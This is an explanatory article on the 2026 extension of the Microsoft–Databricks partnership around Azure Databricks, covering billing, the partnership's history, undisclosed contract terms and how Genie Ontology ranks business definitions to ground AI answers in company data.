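# The July 2026 extension of the Microsoft and Databricks partnership

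## Microsoft, Databricks and the cloud service they sell together

Azure Databricks is a cloud service in which companies store data, analyse it and build AI systems that use it. Databricks, a San Francisco software company, makes the core software. Microsoft sells the service as one of its own products and handles billing and customer support. The two companies launched it in 2017, and in July 2026 they extended their partnership into the 2030s (Microsoft, 2026).

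### What each company sells

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rents out computing, storage and software services. Customers use machines in Microsoft's data centres over the internet and pay for the time they use, instead of buying and housing their own. Azure's main rivals are Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud.

Databricks sells software that runs on all three of these clouds. Its founders created Apache Spark, a free, open-source program that splits a large computation among many machines. For example, to add up a year of sales, Spark has each machine total a share of the records, then combines the results. Databricks built a commercial platform around Spark and later added databases and AI tools. The company says more than 20,000 organisations use the platform. In August 2026 Databricks (2026) reported a revenue run-rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) above $7 billion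 and closed a funding round that valued it at $190 billion. *Databricks valuation talks hit $225bn, nearly 20% above August* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company, which is still private, was in early talks in November to raise money at a valuation of about $225 billion.

A cloud provider earns money from another company's software because the software needs machines to run on. The usual unit of rental is the virtual machine, a slice of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. On Azure a customer typically pays for the virtual machines and, on top, for Databricks Units (DBUs), the measure of usage in which Databricks bills. Microsoft's *Azure Databricks pricing* lists how many DBUs each type of machine uses up in an hour. One common type, with four virtual processors and 16 gibibytes of memory, uses 0.75. A customer that runs ten of these for two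 hours therefore owes:

- 20 machine-hours, at Azure's price for that machine
- 10 × 2 × 0.75 = 15 DBUs, at the price for that kind of work
- smaller charges for disks, storage and network addresses

Microsoft earns revenue from the machine-hours regardless of who wrote the software. A customer that installed plain Apache Spark on the same ten machines would pay Azure for the same 20 machine-hours and no DBUs. A cloud provider therefore has a reason to attract other companies' software, even when it competes with the provider's own products. Microsoft also collects the DBU charge, which pays for the Databricks platform. The companies did not disclose in their 2025 and 2026 announcements how they divide that charge.

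### From a sales table to an AI agent

Most of what companies do with Databricks starts from tables. A database table holds records of one kind, with one record to a row and one property to a column. A small shop's table, under the name `sales`, might look like this:

| order | date | region | product | amount ($) | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 2 March | North | kettle | 40 | paid |
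| 1002 | 3 March | South | toaster | 60 | paid |
| 1003 | 9 March | North | lamp | 25 | paid |
| 1004 | 12 March | North | kettle | 40 | refunded |

SQL is the standard language for putting questions to such tables, and a question in SQL is a query. This one adds up the paid orders in each region:

```
SELECT region, SUM(amount)
FROM sales
WHERE status = 'paid'
GROUP BY region;
```

The result is 65 for North and 60 for South. Without the `WHERE` line, the database also counts the refunded kettle, and North comes to 105. Both queries run without an error. The right query for "how much did we sell?" depends on whether the shop counts refunded items as sales, which the table doesn't show.

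Companies used to keep such tables in a data warehouse, a database for analysis that accepts only data in a fixed structure. Everything else, such as scanned invoices, web logs and photographs, went into a data lake, which is cheap storage for files of any kind. To use both, companies had to copy data from one to the other, and the copies stopped matching over time. A lakehouse keeps raw files and managed tables in one place, so that analytics and AI use the same copy.

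Databricks does this with Delta Lake, an open-source format that its founders created. Delta Lake keeps the rows of `sales` in ordinary files, along with a log that lists which files make up the current version of the table. When the shop refunds order 1004, the software can write a new file with the corrected row and then add one log entry that replaces the old file with the new one in the current version. A query that runs at that moment reads either the old version or the new one, never a mixture. Other programs can read the same files because the format is public.

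Unity Catalog is Databricks' register of data and AI assets, and it records who may use each one. For the shop, it would hold an entry for `sales` with the table's columns, its location and the people or groups allowed to read it. When an analyst runs the query above, Databricks checks this register first. Databricks describes the lakehouse on Azure as combining data in open formats with central control through Unity Catalog.

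A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces whole answers by repeating this prediction. It can also write SQL queries, because SQL is text. But the shop's orders were not in its training text, so without the table, any answer it gives about sales in the North would be a guess. Grounding means making a model answer from specified data instead of from what it learned in training.

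An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases, search and email. Suppose a manager types, "How much did the North region sell?" The agent sends the question and a description of the available tables to an AI model. The model writes a query, the agent sends it to the database, and the database returns 65. The agent passes that figure to the model, which puts it into a sentence. If the manager also wanted to send the figure to a colleague, the agent would then call an email tool. Genie, Databricks' family of AI assistants, works roughly this way on company data.

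### What "first-party" means

A first-party service is a service the cloud provider sells as its own, even if another company develops much of it. More commonly, a customer buys software through the provider's online marketplace, where other companies list their products, or rents bare machines and installs the software itself.

| | First-party service | Marketplace purchase | Own installation |
|---|---|---|---|
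| Who develops it | The cloud provider, alone or with another company | The software company | A software company or an open-source community |
| Who bills for it | The cloud provider | Usually the cloud provider, on the software company's behalf | The software company, or nobody if the software is free |
| Who supports it | The cloud provider | The software company | The customer's own staff, or a firm they hire |

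Microsoft's *Azure Databricks* product page describes the service as "sold and supported directly by Microsoft", and customers can charge their usage to their existing Azure agreement. Microsoft's *5 reasons Databricks runs best on Azure* describes the Azure version as the only first-party one, which would mean that Databricks has no equivalent arrangement with Amazon or Google. This is sales material, but outside accounts agree on the billing. Databricks invoices customers itself on every other cloud, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Azure Databricks Explained*. Palmer (2026), in *Databricks Pricing Explained*, describes the usual pattern as a charge in Databricks Units (DBUs) plus a separate bill from the cloud provider for machines, storage and outgoing data.

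Support also depends on which company the customer deals with. Microsoft includes basic Azure support in the price of Azure Databricks. This covers billing and subscription management, but customers must buy a support plan to get technical help, according to Microsoft's *Azure support plans FAQ*. Customers who deal directly with Databricks order their support from Databricks. Without such an order, they get public documentation and a help centre, according to Databricks' *Customer Support Handbook* (2022).

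The term can mislead about development, since Microsoft did not write the core of the product. *A technical overview of Azure Databricks*, written for the 2017 launch by Peter Carlin, a Microsoft engineer, and Matei Zaharia, a co-founder of Databricks, describes what each company contributed. Databricks brought its tuned version of Spark and its notebooks, shared documents in which analysts write and run code. Engineers from both companies built the fast connections to Azure's storage. Azure supplied the machines, the database that holds information about scheduled jobs, and the sign-in system. The customer chose the type and number of machines, and the overview says that "Databricks manages all other aspects". A customer who finds a fault in the Spark engine calls Microsoft, although Databricks wrote that software.

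Microsoft's *Understand Azure Databricks architecture* divides the service into a control plane and a compute plane. The control plane runs the web page where the analyst types a query. It also schedules jobs and starts machines, but it does not process the customer's data. The compute plane is the set of machines that read the files and process the data. In the original design, these machines run in the customer's own Azure subscription, the account through which it rents its other Azure services, and they appear on its bill as virtual machines. In the newer "serverless" design, they run in a subscription that belongs to the Azure Databricks service. The customer no longer chooses or sees them, and the price per DBU covers their cost.

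Microsoft says the arrangement involves more than a single invoice. In a 2026 blog post, it wrote that the two companies engineer the service together, follow one plan for integrating it with other Microsoft products and coordinate their selling. A marketplace listing would not normally involve any of that. It is harder to establish how much the closer integration is worth to a customer, because the underlying platform is the same on every cloud.

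### From the 2017 launch to the 2025 extension

Microsoft (2017) presented a preview of Azure Databricks on 15 November 2017 at Connect(), its yearly developer event, in New York. The preview already worked with Azure's storage and databases, Azure Active Directory (Microsoft's sign-in service, now Microsoft Entra ID) and Power BI (Microsoft's program for charts and reports). On the same day, Databricks (2017) said it made the deal because customers wanted Spark on Azure. Carlin and Zaharia said Databricks' additions could make Spark jobs 10 to 100 times faster, but they published no benchmark with the claim.

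The finished service went on sale on 22 March 2018, according to *Microsoft Officially Launches Azure Databricks Analytics Service* (Hernandez, 2018). This is why some accounts date the first-party service to 2017 and others, including Databricks' own, to 2018.

Microsoft became a shareholder within a year, joining a $250 million funding round in February 2019 led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The round valued Databricks at $2.75 billion. Databricks (2019) said Azure Databricks had sped up adoption of its platform during 2018, when its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million, and described Microsoft's investment as building on that success.

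When Databricks (2021) raised $1 billion in February 2021, at a valuation of $28 billion, Microsoft invested again, and its rivals AWS and Google's parent company, through its investment fund CapitalG, invested for the first time. All three invested again in a $1.6 billion round later that year, but Databricks did not disclose how much each contributed, SiliconANGLE (2021) reported. Databricks (2023) listed all three as investors again in November 2023, at a valuation of $43 billion. Microsoft also joined the round that Databricks (2026) announced in February 2026, at a valuation of $134 billion. Databricks did not name Microsoft among the investors in its August 2026 round.

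Databricks has confirmed in its own announcements that Microsoft invested in it repeatedly. The announcements do not include the size of Microsoft's stake or any sign that the money bought exclusivity. Databricks has taken capital from all three cloud companies whose machines it runs on, and in 2023 its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, was still presenting the choice among the three clouds as an advantage for customers.

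On 12 June 2025, at Databricks' annual conference, the partners announced what Databricks (2025) called a "multi-year early extension". "Early" means that they renewed the agreement before the existing one had run out. They published neither its length nor its value. The concrete content was a set of links between products, some of them already finished:

- **Azure AI Foundry**, Microsoft's service for building AI applications (now Microsoft Foundry), had gained a direct connection to Azure Databricks.
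- **Power Platform**, Microsoft's tools for making simple business applications with little or no programming, had gained one too.
- **SAP Databricks**, a version of the platform for customers of the German business-software company SAP, was soon to arrive on Azure.

Beyond these, the companies promised "continuous advancements" and further integration, without dates or targets.

The renewal itself may have mattered more to customers than the list. Azure Databricks competes directly with Microsoft Fabric, Microsoft's own data and analytics platform, so a company about to move its data onto the service had reason to wonder how long Microsoft would keep selling it. Snodgrass, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, which studies Microsoft's products and licensing, judged in *Databricks Gets More Azure-Entrenched with Extended Partnership* (2025) that the extension eased that concern. It could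 do so only for the length of the contract, which the partners had not disclosed to customers.

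## What the July 2026 agreement commits each company to

On 23 July 2026 Microsoft and Databricks announced that they had extended their partnership into the 2030s. Databricks will run more of its own business on Azure Databricks and use more of Microsoft's processors. Microsoft will keep building Databricks' tools into its products. The companies have not published the contract, so outsiders know the terms only from a joint press release, which mixes promises with descriptions of existing products and with advertising.

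### One text, two lengths

Each company published the release on its own website. The promises are the same word for word, so neither copy independently confirms the other. The copies differ only in details. Microsoft wrote that the partners made the announcement "on Wednesday", although 23 July was a Thursday, the day given in dpa-AFX's *Microsoft Deepens Partnership With Databricks For Enterprise AI* (2026). The copy on Databricks' website, issued jointly with Microsoft, says "today". Each copy also refers readers to its publisher's own blog for evidence of "proven business value".

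Both copies also contain the same ambiguity about how long the agreement lasts. In the summary under the headline, the partnership runs "through the 2030s", which would normally mean until the end of 2039, more than 13 years from July 2026. In the opening sentence it extends "into the 2030s", which could describe a contract that ends in early 2030, less than four years from July 2026.

Suppose a bank needs two years to move its data onto Azure Databricks and wants to use the service for eight more. It needs the arrangement to last until 2036, which the first wording covers but the second may not. Press reports mostly used the second, weaker wording, including Quartz and SiliconANGLE's *Databricks and Microsoft expand Azure partnership into the 2030s* (2026).

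### New promises, continuing work, plans and sales claims

The statements in the release differ a good deal in how firm they are:

| Statement | Kind | What the companies left out |
|---|---|---|
| The partnership extends "into" or "through" the 2030s | New undertaking | The end date |
| Databricks will "deepen its use" of Azure Databricks for its core operations | New undertaking to enlarge an existing use | Which operations, how much and by when |
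| Databricks will build its "unified lakehouse" with Azure Databricks | Plan | A date, and what happens to its present lakehouse |
| Databricks will expand its use of Cobalt and "plans to adopt" Cobalt 200 | Plan | A date and the number of machines |
| Microsoft will "continue integrating" Databricks' platform into its products | Continuation | New products, dates and targets |
| Cobalt 200 delivers "up to 50% better performance" | Sales claim | The test behind the figure |
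| Azure Databricks is "proven at enterprise scale" | Sales claim | Measurements from Databricks' own use |

The commitments involving Cobalt and Databricks' own operations are new. Databricks mentioned neither when it announced the June 2025 extension. It did promise then that the two companies would "continue to deliver deep integrations" with other Microsoft products, and Microsoft made a similar promise in 2026. Most of what the 2026 release adds is therefore what Databricks commits to as a customer of Microsoft. The partners also named a decade this time, but they never disclosed the length of the 2025 extension, so outsiders cannot tell how many years the new one added.

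### Databricks' own operations

The release's opening paragraph says Databricks "will deepen" its use of Azure Databricks, but a later section says it already "runs" its core business operations on the service. SiliconANGLE wrote that Databricks "plans to run" core operations there, and ITPro's *Microsoft and Databricks target AI business context gains in partnership expansion* describes a plan to build a "new" lakehouse, though the companies did not use the word "new". The reading that best fits the whole release is that some of the work already runs on Azure Databricks and the share will grow.

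Databricks was using its own software long before the deal. In June 2025 Bruce Wong, its head of data platforms, gave a conference talk about the company's internal lakehouse, which Databricks' *Summit Live* describes as a system that all employees and teams use. Databricks also advertised a talk on its finance department, which combines accounting, sales, staff and planning data on the platform so that people stop arguing about which figure is right. Neither description identifies the cloud these systems run on. The 2026 agreement adds a promise to do more of this work on Azure.

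*How Databricks' Data Team Built a Lakehouse Across 3 Clouds* (Pohl and Acharya, 2021) gives an idea of what such a move involves. It describes the system that handled Databricks' logs, the automatic records of what its service does. The system processed half a petabyte (500,000 gigabytes) a day in more than 50 regions across AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. In each region, a program saved the logs to local storage and a scheduled job loaded them into a local table. Another job filtered that table and copied the result into one central table, in a region the account does not name.

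The team once had to send part of this data to a different cloud without stopping the system. It did so in four steps:

1. Copy the central table to the other cloud, along with the log of its changes.
2. Change the settings so that new rows of the chosen kind go to the new table.
3. Run the copy again, which transfers only what changed since step 1.
4. Delete from each table the rows that now belong in the other.

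Databricks therefore knows how to move a large internal table to Azure. But in the 2021 design, part of the work has to happen wherever customers' machines run. Databricks could keep the central table on Azure, but it would still collect logs from its AWS customers on AWS. If the company still works in a similar way, "core business operations" cannot mean everything it does. The release doesn't define the phrase, and Databricks could satisfy it by moving only its finance and sales analysis.

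### What a supplier's own use proves

The companies present Databricks' "dogfooding" of Azure Databricks (using its own product in daily work) as a reason for customers to trust the service. In its advertisement for the finance talk, Databricks called a company's use of its own platform the "most credible proof" of its power. *Microsoft and Databricks Extend Partnership Into the 2030s* (Allen, 2026) called the decision "a massive endorsement".

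If Databricks does its accounts on Azure Databricks, a serious fault can delay its own accounts as well as its customers', so it has an extra reason to fix the fault quickly. Its staff will also notice awkward features that a test would miss. The arrangement would show that the service can handle the internal work of a large company with a lot of data.

The decision is much weaker evidence that another company would do equally well. Pohl and Acharya wrote that fewer than ten engineers built and maintained the log system. Those engineers could get help from the colleagues who wrote the software, which an insurer with a data team of the same size cannot do. The decision also does not show that the service is good value, because Databricks has not disclosed what it pays.

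Databricks's use of its own software is weak evidence of how that software compares with others, because Databricks would be unlikely to run its business on a competitor's platform. Its choice of Azure is more informative, since it could do the same work on AWS or Google Cloud. But Databricks announced that choice as part of a deal with Microsoft, and outsiders don't know what it received in return. A better price or more help with sales could explain the decision just as well as a technical advantage.

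The companies published no figures with the announcement comparing results before and after the move. Data on running costs, failures and the time that typical jobs take would help readers assess it.

### More work on Microsoft's processors

Azure Cobalt is Microsoft's line of general-purpose processors, built on the Arm design. Databricks already uses the first version, Cobalt 100, and plans to adopt its successor, Cobalt 200. The newer chip encrypts memory by default, scrambling the data a machine is working on so that someone who gets at the memory hardware cannot simply read it. The companies claim up to 50% better performance, which is a best-case figure.

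The release leaves open whether Databricks will use these chips for its internal operations, for processing customers' data, or for both. Judson Althoff, the chief executive of Microsoft's commercial business, said customers would benefit from the added performance, which suggests that at least some of the chips will serve them. Customers of serverless Azure Databricks don't choose their machines, so their work could move to Cobalt without any action on their part.

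InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists virtual machines with Cobalt 200 among the highlights of Microsoft's November conference. That concerns Microsoft's supply of the chip, but in July the partners gave no date for Databricks' move to it.

### Microsoft's promise to continue

Microsoft's main commitment is to "continue integrating" Databricks' platform across its products. The release lists eleven products and product groups, including Power BI, Teams, Copilot and OneLake, the shared data store beneath Microsoft Fabric. It describes these integrations mostly in the present tense, as something customers already have.

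Much of what the agreement covers already existed. The links to Power BI, Foundry and Power Platform were all in place by June 2025. Databricks had launched the AI tools at the centre of the announcement a few weeks earlier, on 16 June: Genie One, an AI assistant for business teams, and Genie Ontology, the store of business context that Genie searches before it answers (Databricks, 2026). Before March 2026, Microsoft had also written on its Fabric blog that Azure Databricks would be able to store data directly in OneLake. The July release cites the June announcements as evidence of "continued investment".

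A customer therefore cannot use the release to hold Microsoft to any particular feature. Improving one connection a year would still count as continuing to integrate. Microsoft did not explicitly say that it will keep selling Azure Databricks as a first-party service for the whole period, though extending the partnership would make little sense if it stopped.

### The reasons the executives gave

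Ghodsi, Databricks' chief executive, said that building Genie and Unity AI Gateway (Databricks' checkpoint for calls to models and tools) into Microsoft's products lets companies bring their data together and ground AI in knowledge of their business. He said they can then use agents and models while controlling costs and access.

Althoff said the next generation of AI will depend on how well organisations "turn their unique knowledge into intelligence". Competitors can rent the same AI models, so on this view a company's advantage has to come from what it knows about its own customers and operations. Althoff added that Databricks' use of Azure Databricks and Cobalt would bring customers better performance and more confidence in the service.

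Both executives describe a plausible problem. The companies say most businesses still struggle to connect AI to trusted knowledge, which SiliconANGLE called "a persistent obstacle". That is a reason to build tools such as Genie, which Databricks was already doing, but it doesn't explain why Databricks should move its own operations to Azure. Althoff, whose company rents out the machines, discussed both that move and Cobalt, but Ghodsi's published statement mentions neither.

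### The undisclosed terms

The companies left out most of what an outsider would need to judge how far the agreement binds them:

- **Contract value.** They gave no total for what either will pay the other.
- **Minimum spending.** Large customers often promise a cloud provider a certain amount of spending over several years, usually in return for a discount, and owe the difference if they use less. The release does not show whether Databricks made such a promise.
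- **Revenue split.** They did not say whether the deal changed how they divide customers' payments.
- **End date.** They gave neither a year nor the conditions under which one of them could leave early.
- **Exclusivity.** They did not say whether the deal limits what either may do with competitors.
- **Work moved from other clouds.** They did not say how much of Databricks' internal work ran on AWS or Google Cloud before, or how much will move.

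The companies call Databricks' growing use of Azure a "commitment", but what that means depends mostly on whether the agreement sets a minimum spend. Databricks would owe money if it agreed to a minimum and then changed its mind, but otherwise it may only have announced an intention.

Other companies have published such figures. Snowflake (2026), a competitor of Databricks, announced in May that it would spend $6 billion over five years on AWS's AI services and Graviton processors, which are Amazon's own Arm chips. Amazon's *Snowflake Expands AWS Collaboration with $6B Commitment* (2026) adds that most of Snowflake's customers run on AWS, which makes the partnership important to Snowflake. Whiting (2026), in *ClickHouse Inks Expanded SCA With AWS As AI Increases Data Demands*, reported in November that ClickHouse, a database company, put its own five-year agreement with AWS at $1.5 billion.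 Companies in this business can therefore choose whether to disclose such sums. Keeping the sum secret does not show that it is small, since the partners may want to keep their prices from competitors.

Indirect evidence suggests that the agreement does not stop Databricks from selling on AWS or Google Cloud. AWSInsider's *After Oracle Deal, AWS Strengthens Databricks AI Partnership* (2024) describes an agreement under which Databricks uses Amazon's Trainium chips to train and run AI models. Databricks (2025) announced a partnership with Google Cloud on the same day it announced the previous extension with Microsoft. Databricks' *What unified data and AI platform works across AWS, Azure, and Google*, an undated page for developers, promotes the freedom to move between the three clouds. Barring sales on AWS or Google Cloud would contradict this part of Databricks' business, but the evidence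 does not rule out a narrower restriction, for example on where Databricks runs its own finance system.

News reports up to early December 2026 give none of the missing terms. Microsoft is publicly traded and may have added details in its financial filings or calls with investors. Databricks is private and doesn't have to publish such filings. Its chief executive called 2026 a terrible year to go public, according to *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion Valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the company lists in the United States, it will have to publish a prospectus describing the contracts on which its business substantially depends, although companies can often redact prices and other sensitive details.

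## What business context is and how Genie Ontology supplies it

Business context is the information, besides the data itself, that a person or an AI system needs to interpret a company's data correctly. It includes definitions of terms, calculation rules, how tables relate to one another and which sources to trust. For example, a shop may have a rule for whether a refunded kettle counts as a sale. Genie looks for this information in Genie Ontology.

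### Definition

Databricks' *What's the best platform for giving AI business context?* defines the term as "authoritative definitions, metrics, relationships, and domain knowledge" that let AI read company data correctly. The definitions need to be authoritative because many companies define the same thing in several ways. Alase and Tomlinson's *Operationalizing Genie Ontology in Your Data Stack* gives the example of "customer". The sales department may count only active accounts as customers, while the support department may count every account that ever existed. Each definition suits its department, but the two produce different totals.

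Context also covers what a new employee would ask a colleague about a table. Alase and Tomlinson describe a table named `fct_rev_daily` with a column named `rev_amt`. An AI model can guess from the names that these hold revenue, but it can't tell whether the figures include refunds. A one-line description of the table is enough to make that clear.

Ghodsi used "context" more broadly when Databricks launched Genie Ontology in June. TechTarget's *Databricks intros new Genie, data management tools to aid AI* quotes him describing it as getting all of an organisation's data and connecting it to the AI. He added that he would not say Databricks had "completely solved context". An AI system can have access to every table in a company and still count the wrong thing, so the narrower meaning is more useful for judging the product.

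### Training, text retrieval, semantic layers and formal ontologies

Business context is stored outside the language model. When someone asks a question, Genie searches the context and passes the relevant parts to the model along with the question. The company can therefore change a definition without retraining the model, and Databricks can switch to a different model. Databricks' *Pushing the Frontier for Data Agents with Genie* describes a design that uses different models for planning, searching and writing code. If a company instead trained a model further on its own documents, its definitions would be spread across the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Nobody could look up or edit a definition there, and each change would require more training.

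Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also keeps knowledge outside the model. Usually, software finds passages that resemble the question and gives them to the model, but a passage that resembles the question isn't necessarily trustworthy. If finance and sales have each written a definition of revenue, both will match the question "What was our revenue?" about equally well. Genie Ontology adds a ranking to choose between them. Genie also takes its figures from governed data, which it looks up through SQL, rather than from documents. Databricks presents this data as the ground truth. The context helps Genie choose the right table and formula, and the database then calculates the number.

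A semantic layer is a set of fixed definitions that sits between the tables and the people or programs that query them. For example, staff define revenue once as the sum of paid orders, and every dashboard then uses that formula. This is reliable, but it covers only the terms that staff have defined. Genie Ontology includes a semantic layer and supplements it with definitions that software extracts from existing work. Alase and Tomlinson advise companies to model the few figures that must be right (the "head") and let Genie infer the rest (the "tail").

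Mariani (2026), in *Four AI Pillars and a Wide-Open Opportunity*, doubts the second half of that plan, writing that indexing and ranking have historically had trouble with the messy table structures of real companies. His article appears on the website of AtScale, which sells a semantic layer, so he has a commercial interest in the older method.

In computer science, an ontology is traditionally a formal map of the concepts in a field, written so that software can reason with it. An ontology for a fitness app might state that every workout belongs to exactly one member, and a program could then flag any workout with two. Genie Ontology is a looser collection of definitions, rules and links. Sequeda (2026), a specialist in knowledge graphs, objects in *Databricks Data+AI Summit 2026* that Databricks uses the word "pretty loosely" compared with the past 20 years of practice. Databricks partly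 agrees. When ali_lmalki asked about the drawbacks of automatic curation in *Genie Ontology*, a thread on the company's community forum, a Databricks employee replied that the product is not yet "a full formal/queryable ontology".

### One question with two possible answers

Suppose a company runs a fitness app. In November 2026 a director asks, "How many active users did we have last quarter?" The marketing department counts everyone who opened the app as active, while the product department counts only people who finished a workout. The company's `events` table has these rows for July to September:

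| member | date | platform | action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 July | phone | workout |
| Ana | 9 August | web | workout |
| Ben | 14 July | phone | opened |
| Chloe | 2 August | web | opened |
| Chloe | 20 September | web | workout |
| Dev | 11 September | phone | opened |

All four people opened the app, so marketing's answer is 4. Only Ana and Chloe finished a workout, so the product department's answer is 2. Someone who added the number of phone users to the number of web users would get 5, because Ana used both.

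An AI model without business context has only the table and its column names. It might count everyone in the table and answer 4, and the director would have no sign that another department would have answered 2. A more careful model would ask what "active" means, but the director may not know that the departments disagree. "Last quarter" is also uncertain, since it means July to September only if the company's financial year follows the calendar.

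### Knowledge that staff define

Genie Ontology combines two kinds of knowledge, which Databricks calls modeled and learned. Staff write and approve the modeled kind. Databricks' *Unity Catalog semantics* lists four tools for it:

- Metric views hold the formulas for important figures.
- Domains group tables and other assets by business area, such as sales or finance.
- Pages explain terms in ordinary prose, with synonyms and links to the relevant data.
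- Certification marks an asset as trusted, and deprecation marks it as outdated.

A metric view separates measures, the figures to calculate, from dimensions, the ways to group them. The product department could define the measure "active users" as the number of different members with a workout, and offer month and platform as dimensions. Databricks' *How do I teach AI what our business terms and metrics mean?* explains that the database calculates the result only when someone asks for it, using the grouping they request. The database counts 2 people for the quarter and 1 for each of July, August and September. Adding the monthly figures would give 3, because Ana exercised in two of the months and would be counted twice.

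Published Pages take priority over anything Genie has learned, so it matters who can publish them. According to Databricks' *Pages*, all users in a company's account can publish and manage Pages by default. A company that wants only its finance team to define revenue has to restrict that permission. However, only users with curator rights can certify a Page.

### Knowledge that Genie extracts

Genie produces learned knowledge by extracting short statements, or snippets, from work that staff have already done. One example in Databricks' *Genie Ontology* is the rule that a lead counts as "qualified" only after the company has booked a demo. Another snippet directs questions about revenue to an assistant that the finance team maintains. In the fitness company, Genie could learn the product department's definition from a dashboard titled "Active users" whose query counts only workouts, without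 anyone having to write a Page first.

Databricks described the sources of this knowledge more broadly at launch than in its documentation. The launch announcement listed files, support tickets, chats and meetings among them. The documentation lists metric views, dashboards, SQL queries and Genie Agents, which are assistants that staff set up for a particular subject. It also includes, as a test feature, definitions from reporting tools such as Power BI. Databricks lists Google Drive, Jira and Confluence under a separate feature, Genie Search, so Genie may be able to find a rule in a Confluence document without turning it into a scored snippet.

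The feature was also less widely available than the July partnership announcement might suggest. Databricks' *AI/BI and Genie One release notes 2026* (2026) records that snippets entered public preview on 2 July, but customers had to request access. Databricks turned the ontology on by default on 6 August and opened snippets to all customers on 13 August. On 22 October, it began extracting snippets from queries that outside tools run on Databricks.

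Staff cannot edit a snippet, but they can change the dashboard or query it came from, or write a Page or metric view that overrides it. They can see which snippets Genie used for an answer, but the Databricks employee on the forum confirmed that there was no export and no full log of what Genie had newly learned. A Databricks partner in the same thread called this the main obstacle for regulated companies, which may need to prove who approved a change. Sequeda shares this concern about who governs the learned layer. He also dismissed Databricks' announcement that it had created 4.5 million snippets internally, because the number doesn't show whether they are accurate.

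### How authority scores work

Genie needs a way to choose between snippets that disagree. Sundell, Wong and Georis, in *Introducing Genie One, Genie Agents, and Genie Ontology*, list five signals that determine how much weight a definition gets:

1. where it came from
2. the authority of its author
3. how often people rely on it
4. how closely it connects to certified and widely used assets
5. how recent it is

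Databricks also counts how often past queries read each table column and feeds these counts into the ontology, according to Databricks' *What's new with Unity Catalog at Data + AI Summit 2026* (2026).

Databricks calls the ranking method OntoRank and compares it to PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages. In PageRank, a page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it, so one link from a major newspaper can raise a page's score more than several links from personal websites.

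Databricks has not published its formula, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose every item starts with 1 point and passes on half its score, split equally among the items it relies on. Three marketing dashboards use marketing's definition of an active user. Only one report uses the product department's definition, but it is the report for the company's board, and six team reports take their figures from it.

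| Item | What relies on it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each marketing dashboard | nothing | 1 |
| Marketing's definition | 3 dashboards | 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Each team report | nothing | 1 |
| Board report | 6 team reports | 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4 |
| Product's definition | the board report | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 |

Marketing has three direct users and the product department has one, but the product department has the higher PageRank-style score, 3 to 2.5, because its one user is important. In a real company, links can be circular, as when two reports draw on each other. Software then repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

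The result depends heavily on the weights. If certification doubled a score and a curator certified marketing's definition, that definition would win by 5 to 3. Outsiders can't check how Databricks weights its signals, but according to its documentation, modeled knowledge, certified assets and curated Genie Agents usually outrank learned knowledge on the same topic. If Genie can't resolve a conflict, it may ask the user to clarify.

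### From the ranking to the answer

Assume that the fitness company has no Page or metric view for active users, so the scores decide. Genie would handle the director's question roughly as follows:

1. It searches the ontology for "active users" and finds both definitions, leaving out any snippet that the director has no permission to see.
2. It ranks the product department's definition first.
3. An AI model uses that definition to write a SQL query.
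4. The database runs the query and returns 2.
5. Genie states the figure and cites the snippet behind it.

The query might look like this:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT member)
FROM events
WHERE action = 'workout'
  AND date BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30';
```

`COUNT(DISTINCT member)` counts Ana once even though she has two workouts. Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* describes the queries Genie Agents generate as always read-only, so a question cannot change the table. The director can click the citation to see the snippet's description, its author and the asset it came from.

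The answer 2 is no more accurate than 4. A director who wanted to know how many people an advertising campaign brought to the app would need marketing's figure. The ontology makes the choice of definition consistent and shows the director where the definition came from. The company would be safer giving the two figures different names, such as "app visitors" and "exercising members", and defining each in a metric view.

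Personal settings can bring back the disagreement. Genie One can remember a user's reporting conventions and apply them in later conversations. These memories are private. If a marketing manager asked Genie One to remember marketing's definition, the manager could get 4 where the director got 2.

### A popular definition that is wrong

A ranking that gives weight to use can favour a widely copied mistake. Sequeda objects that popularity is not the same as importance to the company. If forty dashboards count test accounts as users and one report correctly leaves them out, the dashboards' definition may rank higher.

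Databricks relies on staff to notice mistakes and overrule the ranking. They can certify the correct source, deprecate the wrong ones or restrict access to them so that Genie stops using them. Alase and Tomlinson advise correcting a wrong definition in a Page and a wrong calculation in a metric view. They also recommend testing Genie with questions staff can already answer.

Certification doesn't guarantee correct arithmetic either. *Genie Ontology Ranks Trust, Not Correctness*, a consultancy's blog post, gives the example of a monthly user count made by adding daily counts. At the fitness company, a table of daily totals would show one exercising member on each of three days. A metric view that added these would report 3 active users for the quarter instead of 2, and it could still be popular, recent and certified. The post recommends that companies check how the underlying table was made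 before they trust such a figure. Inspect, a Databricks preview feature, runs smaller queries to check filters, dates and calculations. It may catch some errors of this kind, but no query can recover individual members from a table that holds only daily totals.

### A new rule that nobody has used yet

Suppose the product department decides that from 1 October a member must finish two workouts in a quarter to count as active. Dashboards and queries have used the old rule for years, but none uses the new one yet. The partner on Databricks' forum pointed out that without a history of use, the ranking has to rely on the author's authority and how recent the definition is, so early results may be less reliable.

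Staff can avoid this by publishing the rule as a Page or updating the metric view, since modeled knowledge generally takes precedence even if people have rarely used it. Genie uses a draft Page only in conversations with the draft's owner. Staff should also state when the rule takes effect. Otherwise Genie might apply the new rule to July through September, when the old definition was still in force.

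Databricks has announced that Genie Code, its assistant for data specialists, will flag written definitions that no longer match how people use the data. This helps catch definitions that no one has kept up to date. Just after a rule changes, however, a mismatch may only mean that staff haven't updated their reports, so a person still has to decide whether the definition or the reports are out of date.

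### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In its launch announcement, Databricks acknowledged that much of what matters in a business "lives only in people's heads". Some of this knowledge still shows in people's work, such as the queries they write. If analysts always exclude test accounts, their queries contain a filter that does so, and Genie may learn the rule from the filter but not the reason for it.

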